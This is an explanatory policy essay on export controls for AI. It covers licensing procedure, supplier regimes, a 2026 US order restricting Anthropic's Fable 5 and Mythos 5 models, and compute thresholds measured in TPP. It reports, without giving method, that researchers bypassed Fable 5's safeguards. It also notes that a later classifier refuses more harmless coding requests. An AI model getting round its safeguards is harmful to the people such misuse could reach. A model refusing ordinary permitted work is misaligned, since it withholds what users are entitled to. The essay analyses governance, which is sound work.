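# Export-control principles for AI based on risk thresholds

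## How export controls work and what a statement of principles adds

An export control is a legal duty to obtain a government licence before sending specified goods, software or technology abroad. Governments apply these controls to weapons and to dual-use items, which have civilian as well as military or weapons uses. Dual-use items include lasers, navigation equipment, computers and parts of chemical plants. A published control list describes each item by its technical parameters, so exporters can tell whether they need a licence. Since 2022 the United States has used these controls to restrict sales to China of advanced chips used for artificial intelligence (AI).

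International agreement on AI itself has moved more slowly. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared arms treaties with the state of AI diplomacy and found that governments had so far worked on defining risks and setting voluntary standards. At a 2023 summit in Britain, more than 20 nations, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI carries risks that cross borders. A binding treaty would probably require them to limit what they build at home and admit inspectors. An agreement on exports would require less, so states that cannot agree on an AI treaty might still agree on when exporting AI should require a licence.

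### One licence from start to finish

Suppose a firm in the United States wants to sell a 2,000-litre glass-lined reactor to a pesticide maker overseas. Corrosive chemistry needs such a lining whether the product is a pesticide or a nerve agent. The Australia Group, an informal group of exporting governments, therefore includes reactors like this in its *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026). The entry covers reaction vessels with an internal volume above 100 litres and below 20,000 litres, if every surface that touches the chemicals is made of one of eight kinds of material, among them glass, titanium, tantalum and alloys with more than 40% nickel. An exporter can check the volume and materials on a drawing, and neither depends on who the buyer is or how likely the reactor is to be used to make a weapon. Notes to the list close some loopholes. For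 example, a seller cannot avoid the control by building a controlled part into a larger uncontrolled machine from which the buyer could easily remove it.

An exporter who is unsure how to classify an item can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that licenses dual-use exports, and the answer is due within 14 days. An item on the list does not necessarily need a licence. According to BIS, relatively few dual-use exports do, because the requirement also depends on the destination, end use and end user. If a licence is required, the exporter files an application. According to the National Law Review, a legal news outlet, it usually includes technical specifications, quantities and values, the end user's identity, ownership and actual activities, and a statement of what the item is for.

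The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, the section of the US export regulations on processing applications, sets the timetable. Within nine days the Bureau checks the classification, asks for missing papers, and either decides the case or refers it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the legal basis, and one that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to two committees, then a review board, and finally the President. The whole process has a limit of 90 days.

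A decision can take longer than that limit, because the time spent on several of the most important steps does not count towards it. These include pre-licence checks, in which US officials establish who the recipient is and whether the application is true. They also include the State Department's efforts to get assurances from the buyer's government about the end use, and consultation with other governments where an international arrangement requires it. If the host government prevents a check, the Bureau considers that when it decides.

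Before refusing a license, the Bureau sends the applicant a letter of intent to deny. The Bureau must explain its considerations as far as national security allows and state what changes, if any, would lead it to reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond, and the Bureau can suspend the clock while the parties negotiate. Much of licensing is therefore bargaining over conditions, and a case can end in something other than outright approval or denial.

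If the Bureau approves the reactor, the licence covers that item, that end use and the parties in the application, up to a fixed quantity and value, generally for four years. The exporter must tell the buyer which licence conditions apply to it and, where the licence requires it, get a written acknowledgement. Officials may visit after delivery to check that the reactor is where it should be. The pesticide maker needs separate authorization to resell the reactor to a firm in a third country that the licence does not cover, if the item is controlled for that destination. The Bureau can revoke a licence without notice and can order a shipment back while it is at sea.

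In the European Union, the exporter would apply to a national authority, which normally requires an end-use statement and grants licences for up to two years. The EU's dual-use regulation, whose articles appear in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616* (2016), adds a no-undercut rule, which a purely national system lacks. Before deciding, the authority must check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical transaction and, if so, consult that state. It may still approve the sale, but it must then explain its decision to all the other member states.

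Export controls depend on the offices that run them, and so would an AI agreement that relied on licence conditions. GAO, which audits for the US Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2025) that the Bureau did not give the other departments ready access to all the relevant information on applications. Officials in those departments also told GAO that the Bureau had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. The Bureau replied that the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard provisions. The arm of the Bureau that handles licensing had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although US controls on Russia and China grew a great deal over that period.

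### Unlisted items, and items that are not goods

A weapons programme can get around a control list by buying a vessel just outside the listed size range, or something that nobody thought to list. Catch-all controls address this by requiring a licence for unlisted items when the end use or end user is of concern. Under the EU regulation, an exporter needs a licence if the authority informs it that an item may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, for missiles that could carry them, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who already knows of such a purpose must report it, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds to suspect such a purpose.

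A separate article applies much the same steps to unlisted cyber-surveillance tools that may serve internal repression or serious human rights violations. When all member states agree under this article that a kind of transaction needs a licence, the European Commission publishes this, and the members must consider supporting the item's addition to the international lists. A catch-all can thus cover a technology for which nobody has yet found a good parameter, which makes it attractive for AI. But whether it applies depends on what the exporter and the authority know about the buyer.

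The lists cover software and technology as well as physical goods like the reactor. The Australia Group defines technology as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product. It can take the form of technical data, such as blueprints and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training and advice, including spoken advice. Sending technology abroad electronically or by telephone is also an export. The EU definition of export also includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the Union.

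The Australia Group exempts basic scientific research and technology that is already in the public domain, meaning available without restrictions on its further dissemination. Its software controls apply only where an entry specifically mentions software, and they exclude programs on general retail sale that users can install without much help. These definitions were written when technology was shared as blueprints and software was sold in boxes. They cover AI chips easily enough, but they fit model weights (the numbers learned in training that let whoever holds them run and alter a model) less easily, and access to a model over a network less easily still.

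### Where the rules come from

Most of the lists come from four supplier regimes, which are informal groups of exporting states that agree on common lists and guidelines and apply them through national law. The Nuclear Suppliers Group first met in 1975 and has 48 participating governments (Reitmann, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2025). It keeps one set of guidelines for nuclear material and equipment and another for dual-use items. The Australia Group, formed in 1985, consists of 42 countries and the European Union. Its lists cover chemicals, biological agents, and the equipment and technology that could turn them into weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime, formed in 1987, covers missiles and uncrewed aircraft that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, as well as related dual-use items. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, covers conventional arms and a broad range of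 dual-use goods and technologies. Its 42 participating states include Russia but not China.

All four work by consensus, and none can compel a member to do anything. To see what they can do, it helps to distinguish four kinds of instrument that discussions of AI governance often conflate.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it and may give inspectors a right of entry. Wasil and colleagues regard verification as essential, and their cases mostly support this view. Inspectors check compliance with the ban on chemical weapons, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union ran a secret programme in breach of that convention until defectors exposed the work. A state can also stop allowing inspections that a treaty requires, as Russia did in 2022 under its nuclear arms treaty with the United States.

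Supplier guidelines state what exporting governments intend to do. They can supplement a treaty, as those of the Zangger Committee, an early group of nuclear suppliers, do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use but does not list the equipment, so the committee set out to define what the phrase covered. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the committee decided that its status was informal and its decisions were not legally binding, and by 1974 it had agreed two memoranda of rules. The WTO describes decisions in the Wassenaar Arrangement as "politically binding". In practice, a government that ignores them may face diplomatic consequences but does not break any law.

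An exporter's legal duty comes from a national rule (or, in the EU, from a regulation that national authorities apply), and these rules can implement decisions made by international regimes. In December 2024, for instance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) amended US regulations to reflect decisions from four Australia Group meetings over the previous two years. The UK government (2025) marks entries in its control list with a letter for the regime they came from.

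A statement of principles is looser than any of these. It sets out the grounds on which governments will require a licence, refuse one or attach conditions, and can leave the parameters to later lists and national rules. Established regimes also state principles, but as part of a larger document. The dual-use guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), for example, begin with an objective and a "basic principle" before covering licensing procedures, catch-all controls and conditions for transfers. For AI, the principle would have to come first and stand alone for a while.

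Any government can already control AI exports by national rule, so a statement of principles would mainly help by bringing in other supplier countries. Drawing on long experience as a US export-control official, Wolf (2023) argues in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed* that controls imposed by one country usually become ineffective, because a country rarely keeps a monopoly on a commercial technology and foreign competitors fill the gap. He especially doubts that the United States could extend its law to foreign-made AI software or algorithms, where it controls no chokepoint in the supply. Shared grounds for licensing would give other supplier countries a reason to write matching rules.

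Some evidence suggests that agreement short of a list can have this effect. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and security, reports that Russia has been vetoing new list items in the regimes to which it belongs, and that the Wassenaar Arrangement has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. Members continued to discuss controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing there, and such controls have since appeared in national and EU law. But the governments that acted presumably already held similar views, so this is much weaker evidence of what the United States and China might do with a common text.

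### Preventing catastrophe and keeping a lead

Governments use export controls for two different purposes. One, which Wolf calls "classical", is to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction and destabilising conventional arms. These controls apply in principle to every recipient. The Wassenaar Arrangement describes itself as "not directed against any state or group of states", and SIPRI likewise calls controls under such regimes country-agnostic.

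The other purpose of export controls is to stay ahead of a rival. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then US National Security Advisor, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The controls that followed in October were unilateral, targeted only China, and covered essentially commercial items several steps removed from any weapon. In Wolf's reading, the United States was treating China's ability to make advanced chips as a threat in itself.

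Which states could sign depends on this distinction. A state can accept a rule that denies dangerous items to anyone who fails to meet a condition, because it may meet the condition itself and it benefits when others cannot get the items. No state will knowingly sign a rule meant to keep it behind. An AI principle that includes both the United States and China therefore has to be the first kind of rule, and its wording has to make that believable.

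China's record partly supports this reasoning, but it also suggests that neutral wording, though it may be necessary, is unlikely to be enough. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs states that after joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, China rewrote its nuclear export regulations to follow the group's guidelines and introduced the catch-all principle. India and Mexico once suspected the regimes of blocking access to advanced technology, but both later sought and gained membership of at least one. China's applications to the three remaining regimes, however, stalled over members' concerns about its proliferation record. Since 2023 it has also used export controls on critical minerals to retaliate against the United States and put pressure on Japan.

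Real rules are also hard to classify. The US government justified the October 2022 controls partly by China's development of weapons of mass destruction, which is a classical reason. As a rough test, a control is probably about the danger if the supplier would refuse a transfer to an ally that failed its condition and approve one to a rival that met it. A rule that no buyer may receive certain model weights without protecting them against theft could pass this test, but a ceiling on chip sales to one named country, whatever the use, could not.

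### What an AI principle has to settle

Anyone drafting such a text still has to decide whether to control chips, model weights, access to a model, or some combination, and what should trigger the control. A compute threshold is based on computing power, a capability threshold on what a model can do in tests, and a risk threshold on the estimated probability and severity of harm. The reactor entry shows why choosing a trigger is difficult. A reactor's volume and lining are easy to measure but reveal little about the danger of a particular sale. An estimate of risk addresses that danger directly, but two honest governments could easily disagree about it.

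The last choice is what happens once a transfer crosses the threshold. Governments might only have to notify each other. They might require a licence with conditions of supply, which the recipient must accept beforehand, such as inspection or security measures. Or they might adopt a presumption of denial, refusing unless someone shows strong reasons to approve. This choice limits the other two. States can tolerate a crude trigger that catches many harmless transfers if it only requires a notice, but hardly if it leads to a refusal.

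## What counts as exporting AI

An export licence for a chemical reactor covers one object going to one buyer, but an AI system involves several things that a licence could cover. A developer buys chips, gathers training data, writes learning algorithms and trains a model, whose abilities are stored in its weights. The developer usually keeps the weights on servers and lets customers send requests, called prompts, over the internet. A government could require a licence at any of these points. In June 2026 the United States required one for access to two models, before anyone had settled whether giving a foreigner access to a model is an export.

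### What crosses the border

Export controls suit chips best because chips are goods. They pass through customs, nobody can copy them by downloading a file, and officials can visit a data centre later to check that they are still there. It is harder to tell who really controls them. On 31 May 2026 the US Commerce Department issued guidance that sales of high-end AI chips to Chinese subsidiaries outside China need a licence. FDD inferred in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that American firms had been making such sales without one, possibly for more than a year. The guidance allowed firms to keep running chips they had already bought.

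A chip's owner can also rent out its computing power to someone abroad without moving the chip. According to the lawyer Thomas DeButts (2014), BIS, the US licensing bureau, advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity is not in itself subject to its export rules. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips concerns this kind of rental.

Model weights are a file that can be uploaded or carried out of a country on a drive without customs officers seeing it. SIPRI points out that authorities have to rely on audits and digital forensics to detect such transfers, which usually means finding out afterwards. By then the recipient may have made any number of copies, and no government can be confident of recovering them all. Controls on weights are therefore effective only if they prevent the transfer.

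Training data and algorithms can be transferred in the same way, and algorithms can also be passed on as spoken advice. Most basic learning algorithms are already public and serve almost any purpose. Data can be more revealing, because the way people choose, clean and label it often shows what the model is for.

With remote access, users send prompts and receive answers, but the model does not move. The provider can see this traffic, while a government normally sees none of it. Anthropic, the company that the June order concerned, kept customer data for 30 days for this reason. Access is also the only item on this list that a supplier can reliably withdraw, within hours if necessary, and importing countries may dislike it for that reason. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes access to the best models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days,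 even from allies. It advises dependent states to negotiate guarantees and to keep open-weight models as a hedge.

An AI system's answers are a separate item that export controls might cover. An answer may be a recipe, an essay or working computer code, and nobody can take it back once the user has it. The provider can block it beforehand with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and responses for dangerous content. A licensing office with a 90-day limit cannot review individual answers, so any control on outputs would in practice require providers to run good classifiers.

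### When a model falls under the existing lists

International control lists have no general entry for AI models. They cover a model, if at all, as software or as technology connected with another controlled item. SIPRI explains how an exporter could work out which applies.

Software is controlled if a list describes it by technical parameters, or if someone has "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology is controlled only if it is "required" for the listed item to reach or exceed the performance that puts it on the list. Technology includes technical data such as "models", a word that could conceivably cover trained AI models. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that the word has been in the US regulations since at least 1996, so its drafters are very unlikely to have had trained AI models in mind.

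Suppose a company trains a model to sharpen the images from a thermal camera, and the camera reaches the performance on the control list only with this model. The model probably needs a licence under both tests, because the company designed it for a listed item and it is required for the listed performance. Now suppose an engineer gets help with the same camera from a general-purpose chatbot. Nobody designed the chatbot for cameras, and the engineer could probably have reached the same result without it. The chatbot most likely meets neither test, even if it is by far the more powerful system.

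The tests therefore work best for narrow models. According to SIPRI, many arms producers collect and label their own training data or commission it, which leaves evidence of what a model is for. This evidence helps much less with off-the-shelf products with many uses, which may still end up in weapons. SIPRI also reports that governments differ in how strictly they apply "specially designed", and that controlling all widely applicable models and data would seriously disrupt trade and AI development. It suggests that states publish their interpretations, add entries for particular sensitive uses such as facial recognition, and specify which end uses should trigger a licence.

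Even a model that meets one of the tests is generally exempt from control if it is in the public domain. SIPRI does not explicitly apply this exemption to open-weight models, but the exemption seems to cover those that anyone may download and pass on without restriction. Some developers attach conditions, and their models might not qualify. A catch-all control could in principle still apply to a transfer meant for a weapons programme, though a developer who posts weights on a public website does not know who will download them.

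The public-domain exemption makes sense for scientific papers, where the alternative is licensing ordinary research. But under the same exemption, a developer that publishes a dangerous AI model may be in a safer legal position than one that keeps the model on its servers, monitors its use and can switch it off. An agreement that copied the exemption unchanged would keep this incentive to publish. Without the exemption, the agreement would have to control the first publication, since there is little left to license after that.

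### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity and released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards.

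On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying it would need a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of either model. This included "deemed exports", which are releases of technology to foreign persons inside the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Spencer Fane, the law firm of a customer that later sued, says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

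Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. This one covered every foreign person. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but usually where specific buyers were suspect.

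Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets the Department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Department had never used its power to set interim controls.

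The procedure was also much less extensive than for an ordinary licence. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

The order applied only to "foreign persons", which the regulations define as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, along with companies incorporated outside the United States. A user's location does not show whether they are a foreign person. The order covered a French engineer in Chicago, for example, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

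Talks began at once, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes its main terms, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the annex "at any time" and left the controls on Fable 5 unchanged.

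The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense as a control on who may use a model rather than on what it can do. The Department could vet a list of organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, but it could not vet the public, so there it had to rely on the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had got around.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented". Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Lutnick said in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that neither model needed a licence any more, though S&P Global calls the withdrawal a partial reversal. Access to Mythos 5 stayed narrow for the time being. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government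 on which further partners, American and foreign, should get it. Some of the control therefore seems to have continued by agreement after the legal requirement ended.

### What the government feared and what Anthropic replied

The two main press accounts of the first letter differ on whether Lutnick gave a basis for the restrictions. Bloomberg reported that he gave none. The Reuters report, carried in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), says he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Both accounts can be right if he named the risk that the regulation requires but offered no evidence for it.

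*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the account of David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had shown that someone could get around Fable 5's safeguards, with a result serious enough to compare with a working cyber weapon. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Kessler later told Congress that the order rested on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on the phone call from Amazon's chief executive that the press had reported.

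Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, described the weakness as narrow and the software flaws it exposed as minor and already known. After two more weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. The company added that no developer can make safeguards impossible to bypass, so a rule that recalled a model for any narrow weakness would stop almost all releases.

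These tests are relevant, but Anthropic ran them itself and had a great deal at stake. They also address only part of the government's concern. They suggest that the reported technique gave an attacker little new, but they cannot rule out that a related technique would have reached the much stronger abilities that Mythos 5 has and Fable 5's safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic says that no tester had found a technique that broad, and that government researchers who tested the safeguards considered them extraordinarily strong. The government has not published its own assessment that could be used to check either claim.

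As far as outsiders can tell, a control on outputs ended the dispute. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Neither side has explained which of these steps satisfied the Department.

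Early access may not give a developer much protection against another such order. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. If that is right, the company had already done roughly what President Trump's executive order of 2 June asks developers to do voluntarily, and it still lost the model three days after launch.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

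The US definition of an export, in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, includes sending an item out of the country and releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside it. The second part expressly excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange.

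A customer who uses a hosted model sees none of its weights, architecture or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls it a considerable stretch to treat the model's answer as a release of the model. BIS's earlier positions support this view. It explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Companies have also relied on three BIS advisory opinions about cloud services, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, to conclude that using software remotely without receiving the code is not an export. BIS (2014) answered a question about an online store whose customers run an application in the cloud and never download it. All three opinions were still on BIS's website when the June letter went out.

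The government could answer that a hosted model is different because customers can copy some of it by using it. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of prompts and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The Harvard essay replies that a skilled engineer can, with difficulty, work back from object code to source code, yet the regulations do not count giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export.

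The comparison is fair under the text of the rules. The distillation argument is stronger as a matter of policy, because the copy could be valuable to a rival. But distillation takes a very large number of prompts, which a provider can notice. Distillation is therefore a reason to limit bulk use or check large customers, but a weak reason to require a licence before someone asks a single question.

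Another theory is that some of a model's answers are exports. Rozenshtein observes that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and that some equipment and software for cyberattacks is controlled. An answer that taught someone to build or use such tools could be technology, and it plainly reaches the user. This seems to be the stronger argument, but it covers only a small share of what a model produces. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on all foreign access would then have to be justified as a precaution, on the ground that the filters could not be trusted to stop those answers. The legal question would again depend on the disputed facts. The June letter did not include this argument. It named the models as the controlled items and did not identify any listed item that their answers would help someone to build.

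Even if access is an export, the letter's breadth is hard to reconcile with the rule it relies on. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, but Lutnick also applied it to Canadians and Norwegians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the Department a factual basis for concern about hostile intelligence services, but finds no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on that concern.

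The House of Representatives seems to have assumed that BIS lacked the power to control remote use of items under its rules. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that power. The bill was still pending at the end of June. A vote in one chamber does not decide what existing law means, but it makes it harder for the department to claim that it had the authority all along.

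No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, claiming that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government evidently still believes it has the power, because Kessler later told Congress that developers who do not follow the voluntary process now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal".

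Other countries may reach a different answer. The EU's definition of export includes making software available electronically, which arguably covers a hosted model. If states agreed to license "exports of advanced AI" but left the definition of "export" to national law, one government might require licenses for chatbot subscriptions while another required them only for transfers of weights.

### What a published threshold would have settled

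On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order. The letter, released by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), is a good guide to what was missing. The members asked whether other models had the same capability, and whether the Department had tested them all against one standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted, how long that would take and who would decide.

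A threshold published in advance would have settled most of this, provided it specified what it measured. If the trigger was the underlying model's skill at cyberattacks, both Anthropic models and any rival with the same score would have needed a licence from the day of release, regardless of Amazon's finding. If the trigger was the model as the public receives it, including its safeguards, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have counted separately, and the rule would have had to define when a weakness becomes serious. In June, nobody outside the Department could tell which trigger it had in mind.

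Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for that second kind of trigger with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a technique for bypassing safeguards on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The scale would at least have given the two sides specific criteria to argue about. But the first criterion has a weakness as a basis for export control because it measures danger relative to whatever else is available. As other models improve, the same technique scores lower even if it does just as much harm. Developers also have an interest in a scale that rates most findings as minor.

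Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, an existing holding category in the US control list for items that do not yet have a permanent entry. The Commerce Department could publish the technical parameters that concern it under that category, and every developer could then compare its models with them.

A technical threshold would have left some of the June dispute unresolved. Officials and the company would still have had to establish what Amazon's researchers had found and how bad it was, which requires testers both sides trust. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes a statutory review agency for this purpose, with emergency remedies short of a shutdown. A threshold would also have revealed little about how likely Chinese or Russian intelligence was to use the models, and it could not have given officials legal authority over remote access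 that Congress had not granted.

It also would not have prevented the worldwide shutdown, at least if the rule had still depended on nationality and taken effect the same evening. The provider has to know which customers are foreign, however precisely a government defines the model. Banks and chip exporters identify their customers before doing business with them. A licence rule for access would have to give AI providers time to do the same, or let them rely on something they can already check, such as a vetted list of organisations like the one Lutnick attached to his second letter.

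## Thresholds measured in computing power

Companies can follow an export threshold only if they can check whether they would cross it before they act. Computing power suits this well, because a chip maker knows how fast its chips are and a developer has to plan a large training run in advance. The main numerical thresholds for AI have therefore used computing power, but to measure three different things that people often confuse.

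Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that a developer uses to train a model. For the largest models, it exceeds 10^25. Chip performance is the number of operations one chip can do per second, and a customer's capacity is the combined performance of all the chips the customer can use at once. Multiplying capacity by time and by utilisation, the share of their theoretical speed that the chips actually reach, gives training compute.

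### Measuring chips

US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step is a multiplication followed by an addition, so the formula counts it as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip processes. Chips handle short numbers faster, and multiplying by the length roughly cancels this advantage. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts. The formula excludes the higher speeds that makers advertise for "sparse" data, which consists largely of zeros.

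The fastest version of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,840. The chip works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

Since October 2023, the main US control on AI chips has covered those with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by chip area) is 5.92 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

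The same unit can also determine how hard a licence is to get. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule limits bandwidth because TPP doesn't account for memory. Nvidia's H200, for example, has about the same TPP as the H100, but its faster memory makes it better at running large models. Before export, an independent American laboratory must test samples to confirm the figures. The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States.

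### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule that combined training compute, chip performance and capacity. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, controlled both model weights and chips, on the reasoning that a foreign buyer could obtain an advanced model by getting either its weights or enough chips to train one.

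A developer needed a licence to send a model's weights to any foreign destination if training the model had taken more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted open-weight models, whose weights are public. It also placed no new restrictions on customers who use a model through an app or a programming interface, so it would not have covered most of the access that the government cut off in June 2026.

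For chips, the TPP of a single chip determined whether the rule applied, and the total TPP of an order determined how the order was treated. Companies based in 18 allied countries and territories could generally buy without a licence if they certified that they met certain requirements. Buyers elsewhere could use an exception for small orders, which JD Supra describes as a yearly limit for each recipient. PC Gamer's *Nvidia denounces Biden administration's 'rigged' and 'misguided' new AI chip export restrictions* reports that the administration put that limit at roughly 1,700 advanced chips. Larger orders counted against a fixed allocation for the buyer's country, unless the buyer had accepted security measures and gained approved status.

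Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. BIS then announced that it planned to rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, so the control on weights was still formally in effect when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, but he relied on other powers. Since BIS never enforced the 10^26 threshold, there is no record of whether it would have worked.

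### The rule on remote access

The rule that rescinded it, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and bases its threshold on computing capacity. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a group of 22 countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

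Separate data centres count as one if they pool their resources. Law firms' summaries leave unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all covered customers combined. The National Law Review (2026) describes a limit on the capacity provided to "a company", while WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a limit on the combined access of "companies" covered by the rule. On the second reading, a data centre with twenty small Chinese customers could need a licence even if none of them came near the threshold individually.

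The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre later starts to provide this much capacity to a listed company, BIS treats this as a new transfer of the chips, and the centre's owner or operator needs a licence. Centres that were already doing so had 90 days to get one. Exporters must find out how a data centre checks its customers. If the centre cannot or will not tell them, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the prohibited use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that capacity also counts if a customer from elsewhere uses it to train models for a listed company. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

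By treating a change of use as a transfer, BIS could regulate rented computing power without saying outright that renting it is an export, but this may not be enough. WilmerHale notes that the rule departs from BIS's earlier advice on computing capacity, and that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which has still not become law. The firm also sees BIS's announcement (2026) as a sign of disagreement within the government, because it describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

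An international agreement could adopt this rule's unit of measurement more easily than the rule itself, because the threshold depends on where a customer's parent company is based, and no government on the list would sign an agreement with that condition. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights was closer to something China might accept because it applied to every destination, although its exceptions again favoured named allies.

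### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

Dividing 12 million by the H100's TPP of 15,840 gives 757 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, gives about 750. A data centre with chips twice as fast would reach the threshold with half as many.

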